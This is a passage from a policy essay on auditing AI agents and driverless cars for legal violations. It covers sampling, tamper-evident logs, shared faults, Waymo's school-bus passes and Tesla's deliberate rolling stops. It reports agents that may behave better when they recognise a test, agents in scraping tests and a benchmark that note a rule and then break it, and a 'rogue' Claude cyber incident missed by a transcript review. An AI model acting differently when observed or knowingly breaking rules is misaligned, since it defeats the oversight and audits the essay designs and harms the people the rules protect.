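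These conditions are weaker than they look. JD Supra's *Third Circuit Holds Judicial Review of Extrapolated Overpayment Determinations is Precluded* describes a case in which a contractor used one sample both to find that a provider called Balko had a high error rate and to calculate a debt of $857,109. Balko objected to this double use, but the federal appeals court held that the law did not let judges review the determination. The objection had some merit, because auditors who extrapolate only from samples that look bad will include some that look bad by chance, and their demands will be too high on average. Calculating the debt from a second sample would avoid this.

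Regulators of AI agents could adopt Medicare's conditions for extrapolating from a sample, so that an operator with few errors would first get a warning and a chance to fix them. They should be more careful about the extrapolation itself. If a sample of 30,000 emails contains six unlawful ones, the best estimate for the month is 2,000, but the true number could easily be from about 730 to 4,350. At the maximum penalty of $53,088 per email, the two ends of that range differ by nearly $200 million. Using the low end would protect the operator from an unlucky sample.

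Extrapolation also suits Medicare because a single payer recovers all the money. A sample of an agent's emails doesn't show who the other 1,994 recipients of unlawful emails are. If the six emails had a common cause, the operator could find the others by searching its full records for the same fault.

### Violations that no sample will contain

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it does not reveal actions missing from the records. The PCAOB warns that an auditor cannot find omitted purchases by sampling the purchases a company recorded. The auditor should instead sample from something the omission would not affect, such as later payments to suppliers. An auditor of agents could similarly sample emails from the mail provider's records, or payments from the bank's, and look for each one in the agent's log.

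Under the PCAOB standard, auditors ordinarily count an item they cannot examine as a departure from the procedure. Applying the same rule to incomplete agent records would stop an operator from lowering its measured violation rate by deleting records of violations.

The list from which an auditor draws the sample may be incomplete, even when the operator is looking hard for problems. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests for a certain kind of serious incident. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the review missed a separate batch of transcripts that contained another incident. The company found the batch only in August, while preparing material for an upcoming investigation by METR, an independent organisation. Even a perfect check of all 141,000 transcripts could not have revealed that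 incident. Operators can reduce the risk of an incomplete list by comparing the number of logged actions with an independent count, such as the number of model calls on their bills.

Reviewers may also see too little of what happened. Many of the coffee-ordering agent's defects could be seen only by comparing several turns of a conversation, as when it lost track of which order the customer was confirming. Reviewers who look at single actions would miss these defects, along with any violation that depends on a record they can't see. An auditor can sample whole tasks instead, but should then report violations per task.

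Agents that recognise a test may behave better in it than they do at work. Auditors can largely avoid this by sampling real work after it is finished, since an agent cannot know which actions they will pick. The protection is weaker if the agent can tell that certain customers or hours are never checked. Reviewing finished work also comes too late to stop harm. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that for most evaluations it had run automated reviews only afterwards, and only on a sample of transcripts. It has since added software that can block certain dangerous actions as they happen.

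Software updates make old samples unreliable. ISO 2859-1 is meant for a series of batches from one producer using one production process, and it treats different processes separately. A new model, a rewritten prompt or an added tool can change an agent's behaviour enough to count as a new process. If the operator updates its agents every week, it needs about 30,000 clean checks for each version, or 120,000 a month. It could run fewer checks by showing that an update cannot affect certain tasks, but a clean record from last month would not be enough. Updates to the AI reviewer need the same care. Pinterest keeps to fixed versions of its labelling model where possible and regularly compares the model's decisions with people's.

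### Who should draw the sample

An operator that checks itself has the same conflict of interest as the states that review their own SNAP cases. It could leave out a week with many violations, redraw a sample that shows a high rate, or resolve every doubtful case in its own favour. Reviewers under pressure may also dismiss warnings too readily, even when they act in good faith. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long.

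The regulator, or an auditor it appoints, should therefore choose the actions to check. At the end of each month, the operator could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of its log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. The regulator would then generate random numbers to select the sample. Before sending the fingerprint, the operator would not know which entries would be chosen, and afterwards it could not change them without detection. The auditor would still need outside records to find actions that were never logged.

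People who do not work for the operator should judge the sampled actions, and a second group should recheck some of them without seeing the first group's answers. The operator could reasonably pay for this, but the regulator should choose the reviewers, because reviewers who depend on the operator for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. The reviewers will see customers' private messages, so they should be bound by strict confidentiality rules and receive only the records they need.

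The operator should still run its own checks throughout the month, so that it can fix faults long before an outside auditor arrives. The results of these checks should guide repairs and help the auditor decide where to look, but they shouldn't be used to judge whether the operator has met its permitted rate.

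## Repeated and deliberate violations that a low overall rate may not excuse

A sample can show that an agent's violation rate is low without showing whether the violations share a cause. A shared cause matters because operators usually run many copies of the same agent. When one person misunderstands a rule, only that person breaks it, but a misunderstanding built into a software release will make every copy break the rule whenever the same situation arises.

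### One fault in every copy

In an invented example, a fleet of driverless taxis makes 100 million trips a year, 50,000 of which involve a stopped school bus, and commits 1,000 violations. The violations could be unrelated errors, or they could all come from one fault that sometimes makes the cars drive past stopped school buses.

| | 1,000 independent errors | One fault repeated 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
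| Overall violation rate | 1 in 100,000 trips | 1 in 100,000 trips |
| Rate on trips that involve a stopped school bus | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Who is at risk | Everyone near the cars, about equally | Children getting on and off buses |
| Repair | Many separate improvements | One change, copied to every car |
| Once someone has noticed a violation | The next one is hard to predict | More are almost certain until the repair |

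A regulator that looked only at the overall rate would treat the two fleets alike, even though the second fleet's violation rate around school buses is 2,000 times the average.

Shared faults also make the yearly total vary far more. If 1,000 independent violations are expected each year, the actual number will be between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of years. If the fleet instead gets new software once a year, and each release has a one-in-ten chance of containing a fault that causes 10,000 violations, the average is still 1,000 a year. But about nine years in ten would have no violations, and the others would have 10,000. Several years without violations would therefore be weak evidence that the next release has no such fault.

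People share some faults too. *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, in School Transportation News, describes a federal study in which 24% of drivers who illegally passed school buses said they did not know the law. Others were in a hurry, were distracted or did not care. Nobody can correct all those drivers quickly, but a company can update its whole fleet within days. This ease of repair is the best argument for letting copies operate at all, and it is also why a fault that persists after a repair deserves more suspicion than a new one.

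### Stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin

Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a car operated by the driverless-taxi company Waymo approached such a bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and students were getting off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side.

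A local television station broadcast video of the incident, and in October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. Its staff wrote in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had probably happened before.

The Austin Independent School District in Texas has cameras on all its buses, and the Atlanta case prompted it to review the video. It found that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. None of its bus drivers had reported these violations, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

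On 20 November the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that put the average at 1.5 violations a week. In one case a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the violations happened after Waymo assured the district, on 5 November, that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo declined.

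### A fix, a recall and more violations

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December. It had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way. All 3,067 vehicles covered by the recall had the fault. Waymo's engineers identified it in October, and the company updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the report.

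The five violations after Waymo's letter are weaker evidence against the repair than the district supposed, because the last of the 19 happened on 14 November, three days before the update had reached every car. However, the fault probably does not explain everything the cameras recorded. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, the first on 25 September, but the district's count reportedly starts in the first week of school in August, before Waymo had broadly deployed the release. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, also objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recall report describes cars that yielded and then moved off too soon, while many of the videos show cars that never visibly slowed or stopped.

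The violations continued. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026. The district recorded another on 25 March.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described one of these cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a wide Austin street. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary, and Koopman expects the final report to take one to two years.

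The January failure differed from the one in the recall report because the car stopped correctly until a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. One kind of violation can therefore have several causes, and removing one cause doesn't show that the violation will stop. The operator's violation count should include the assistant's mistake, because the operator designed a system in which one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

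On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency is keeping the total confidential. At least 19 of the publicly known violations in Austin came before the repair was complete and only about seven came after, so NHTSA must know of many incidents that the district has not publicised.

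Most of the incidents came after the repair, but the repair may still have helped, because the later period was longer and the fleet was driving more. If, to use invented numbers, 40 incidents happened in the 30 million miles before the repair and 60 in the 120 million miles after it, the rate would have fallen by more than 60%, from 1.3 per million miles to 0.5. Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March, which would fit such an improvement. But the company had presented the update as a remedy for the fault, which should do more than make the same violation rarer.

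### A good average and a bad situation

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It puts the reduction at 95% for crashes with serious injuries and 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians. It also reports fewer injury crashes of every type it lists, with reductions ranging from 48% for rear-end collisions to 97% for single-vehicle crashes.

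Independent evidence supports most of this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. In Austin, the rate of reportable crashes was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

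Koopman replies that a good average does not excuse avoidable failures, and that in any specific situation a driverless car should behave "at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver". Koopman argues that a car that can't handle a clear-cut situation should stay out of it until it can, but does not demand perfection everywhere. Koopman would remove stopped school buses from Waymo's operational design domain, the engineering term for the conditions in which a car is meant to operate.

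Koopman also doubts that the record applies to the current cars, because most of the miles came from earlier software. The recall supports this point. The feature for keeping out of the way of buses had always been in Waymo's cars, but it became dangerous only after a change elsewhere in the software.

One difficulty with Koopman's standard is that anyone can divide driving into ever narrower situations. A fleet that was safer than people overall would probably be worse in some of them, such as left turns in fog. Excluding those situations does little harm if the cars can avoid them, but if they can't, applying the standard could take the whole fleet off the road and leave the driving to people who crash more often.

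Suppose Waymo had suspended its cars in Austin during the district's hours, which make up about a quarter of the week, and people had driven a quarter of the cars' miles instead. The cars drove roughly 290,000 miles a week there in late 2025. At the injury-crash rates that Waymo published for Austin at the time, 0.65 per million miles for its cars and 3.34 for people, the suspension would have led to about one extra injury crash every five weeks. The cars were committing about eight school-bus violations in the same time. Counting all injuries alike, roughly one violation in eight would have had to injure someone for the suspension to prevent as many injuries as it caused, and none of them injured anyone.

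That calculation makes Waymo's refusal more defensible than Koopman allows, but it has two weaknesses. It relies on Waymo's own crash figures for a city where the independent study found no clear advantage. It also assumes that Waymo could only suspend service or continue as before, while Koopman lists less disruptive options. The cars could have avoided school bus stops, since districts publish their locations and times, treated every stopped school bus as active regardless of its lights, or carried safety drivers whenever they operated near school buses. The crash record justifies keeping the cars in service, but it doesn't justify the violations, because a company can take such precautions and still keep the benefits of a safe fleet.

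### Per car, per mile and per bus

Waymo says that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, but Koopman calculates the opposite. The district had counted 24 violations for a fleet of about 200 cars, or 12%, while about 1% of human drivers in the area had received a citation. School Transportation News reports a wider gap, with one violation for every four Waymo cars and one for every 263 other vehicles.

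Both comparisons are based on the number of vehicles, but a taxi is driven all day. Waymo's Austin cars had driven 3.22 million miles by June 2025 and 10.72 million by December, so they drove about 7.5 million miles in the second half of the year. With 200 cars, that is 37,500 miles per car, perhaps six times as far as a private car goes in six months.

The district had counted 20 Waymo violations by about early December, or one for every 375,000 miles driven in that half-year. It had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations in all, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Human drivers would match Waymo's rate per mile if they had driven about 2.5 billion miles in the area. Their actual mileage is missing, but it can be estimated by assuming 6,000 miles per vehicle.

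| Method | How many times worse Waymo does than other drivers |
|---|---|
| Per vehicle, School Transportation News | about 65 |
| Per vehicle, Koopman | about 12 |
| Per mile, all 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin | about 5 |
| Per mile, about 600,000 vehicles in the smaller area that Koopman uses | about 1.4 |

The smaller area is the fairer choice, because many vehicles in greater Austin never meet one of the district's buses. With only 20 violations, chance alone could put the last ratio between about 0.9 and 2.2. The evidence does not support the company's claim that Waymo was better than people per mile, but it also does not show that Waymo was much worse.

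Exposure is best measured in encounters with stopped school buses. In January 2026 Waymo said its cars encountered school buses "thousands" of times a week nationwide, and about a tenth of its driving in late 2025 was in Austin. If there were 3,000 encounters a week, about 300 would have been in Austin, and 1.5 violations a week would be one per 200 encounters. With 10,000 a week, it would be about one per 670. The failure rate for stopped buses may be higher, because Waymo did not say how many of the buses had stopped to load or unload.

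Nobody can yet compare the rate at which Waymo's vehicles illegally pass stopped school buses with the rate for human drivers. Bus drivers' one-day counts suggest that people in the United States do this 43.5 million times a year, but the counts don't show how often drivers stop as they should. Someone could estimate that for Austin by counting the cars that did and didn't stop in a random sample of video from the buses. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. The public still needs that number, broken down by city and software version.

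### Do human drivers learn faster?

About 98% of people who received a school-bus citation in Austin's first semester did not get another, according to Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police. Koopman concludes that people are "more trainable" than Waymo's cars.

The 98% figure alone is not enough to show that the fines work. If about 1% of drivers are cited at random in a semester, about 99% of those cited would avoid a second citation even if the fines changed nobody's behavior. The fines may still work, because people who pass the same bus stop every day would otherwise reoffend often.

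Waymo's cars would look almost as good by the same measure. If the 24 violations had been spread at random over 200 cars, they would have involved about 23 different cars, and about 94% of those would have had only one. But this wouldn't show whether Waymo had learned, because all the cars run the same software, which makes the company like one driver with 24 violations. The first citation should have been enough to start a fix for every car.

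### How regulators have responded

Austin fines a vehicle's owner $300 per violation. For 26 violations that comes to $7,800, which may deter a commuter but hardly matters to a company of Waymo's size.

California relies on its power over permits instead. Since 1 July 2026, police officers there have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the manufacturer to send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed the car put people in danger. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the department can restrict, suspend or revoke the manufacturer's permit if the manufacturer submits it late.

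The system suits faults that many cars share, because one department sees notices from the whole state and can look for a pattern. But officers see only a small part of what the cars do, and the department needs mileage to turn a count of notices into a rate. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so the department would have to require it from all of them before comparing their records.

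In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been using them in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

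The ban followed Koopman's logic more than Waymo's. The department did not let a low overall crash rate excuse a specific failure, but it still allowed the cars on city streets, where that failure did not arise. Regulators of other AI agents could do the same. For example, if a retailer's agent kept mishandling unsubscribe requests, they could stop it from sending marketing emails but still let it order stock.

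### Violations built in on purpose

Tesla deliberately programmed its cars to break a rule, whereas Waymo did not want its cars to pass school buses. From October 2020, a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which still required an attentive human driver, could roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The feature worked only where the speed limit on every approach was 30 or less and the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. After NHTSA raised the matter in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and removed the feature with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused.

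Many human drivers also roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and the conditions kept the danger low. But a human driver makes a separate decision each time, while Tesla made one decision for tens of thousands of cars.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart considered such choices in a 2018 consultation. They asked whether designers should program driverless cars to mount the pavement if that would avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle through or keep traffic moving. They also asked whether the cars should ever exceed the speed limit within the margin police already tolerate. In England and Wales, police guidance generally sets that margin at 10% plus 2 mph, so a driver in a 30 mph zone may reach about 35 mph before facing a penalty.

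The speeding question shows why an allowance for error fits deliberate violations badly. When the limit is 30, the margin helps drivers who aim for 30 but sometimes reach 34 because their attention lapses or their speedometers are slightly wrong. A car with precise instruments and a target of 34 would exceed the limit whenever the road was clear, so the margin would become a higher speed limit.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close to a general allowance for violations, because it treats a self-driving vehicle as travelling legally if the risk that it will commit traffic infractions is acceptably low. Like Koopman, it refers to careful and competent human drivers when it sets the aim for safety. The word "risk" fits a car that might misread a faded sign much better than one programmed to drive at 34, which is certain to commit an infraction whenever the road is clear.

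### Can a chosen violation count as an error?

The best argument for counting deliberate violations toward a tolerated rate is that they harm victims no more than accidental ones do. If a regulator tolerates two unlawful emails a year from a retailer, the recipients are no worse off when the retailer sends them on purpose. A regulator that cared only about total harm might let the retailer send both deliberately.

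But the usual reasons for tolerating errors do not apply to deliberate violations. Regulators permit some errors because preventing the last few would cost too much or block lawful work. An operator can prevent a deliberate violation by choosing not to commit it, and gives up only the benefit it hoped to gain. Suppose the retailer's agent makes no mistakes all year, and a manager tells it to email the two most valuable customers who have unsubscribed. The total is within the allowance, but the retailer chose those customers for profit and could have obeyed the law by not emailing them.

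The telemarketing rule protects companies that knowingly use machines that abandon up to 3% of answered calls, but using such a machine is different from deciding to hang up on a particular person. The FTC also openly approved this process, with its known failure rate, and attached conditions. A company that programmed its dialler to hang up on people with foreign accents would be abusing the allowance even if it abandoned only 1% of its calls.

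Some chosen violations are justified. A car that mounts an empty pavement to let an ambulance pass does more good than harm, and staying put could lead to someone's death. Lawmakers or regulators should write exceptions for such cases in advance, with conditions such as driving at walking speed and having no pedestrians nearby. Operators should log each use of an exception separately from errors. If they counted these acts as errors, they would have a reason to make the cars less helpful to ambulances, and if they recorded nothing, nobody could check whether the cars were using the exception just to get around traffic.

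Keeping traffic moving is a weaker justification, because the passenger and the operator benefit while pedestrians bear the risk. Tesla's rolling stops divided the benefit and the risk in the same way. If a full stop at an empty junction is pointless, Tesla could have asked lawmakers to change the rule for everyone.

A fault that the operator knows about but has not yet repaired falls between an honest error and a deliberate choice. Waymo's engineers had identified the school-bus fault in October 2025, but the cars kept driving during school hours until they received the update. The company didn't intend any particular violation, but it could predict that more would follow. Some delay is unavoidable, since a hasty repair may introduce new faults. During that time, an operator should get an allowance for error only if it takes temporary precautions, such as avoiding bus stops.

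| What the operator knew | Example | Should an allowance for error apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, despite reasonable checks | A new release makes a car pass a school bus for the first time | Yes |
| The fault, but no tested repair was ready | Cars keep passing buses while engineers test an update | Briefly, and only with temporary precautions |
| The repair had not stopped the violations | Cars pass buses after the update has reached the whole fleet | No, until the operator restricts the cars and finds the remaining causes |
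| The violation was a design choice | Software rolls through stop signs | No, unless a regulator approved an exception first |

Machine learning makes design choices harder to identify. A car trained on recordings of human drivers might learn to roll through stop signs even though nobody programmed it to. This behaviour is an error until the developer notices it. If the developer then keeps it because passengers like shorter trips, the developer has chosen the violation, just as Tesla did.

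The retailer's agent may also appear to break rules deliberately. In the scraping tests, agents often read a site's terms and then broke them, and in *Unfinished-Bench* they usually wrote a rule down before violating it. Whether the agent has intentions matters less here than what its operator knew. An operator whose logs repeatedly show the agent noting a rule and then breaking it can no longer call the violations unforeseen.

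Auditors would therefore need evidence that a sample of violations doesn't contain, including design documents, training instructions and the date staff first learned of each fault. NHTSA asked Waymo for much of this. It asked how the company first learned of every incident, what it changed in response, when and why, and whether it had taken any cars off the road in the meantime.
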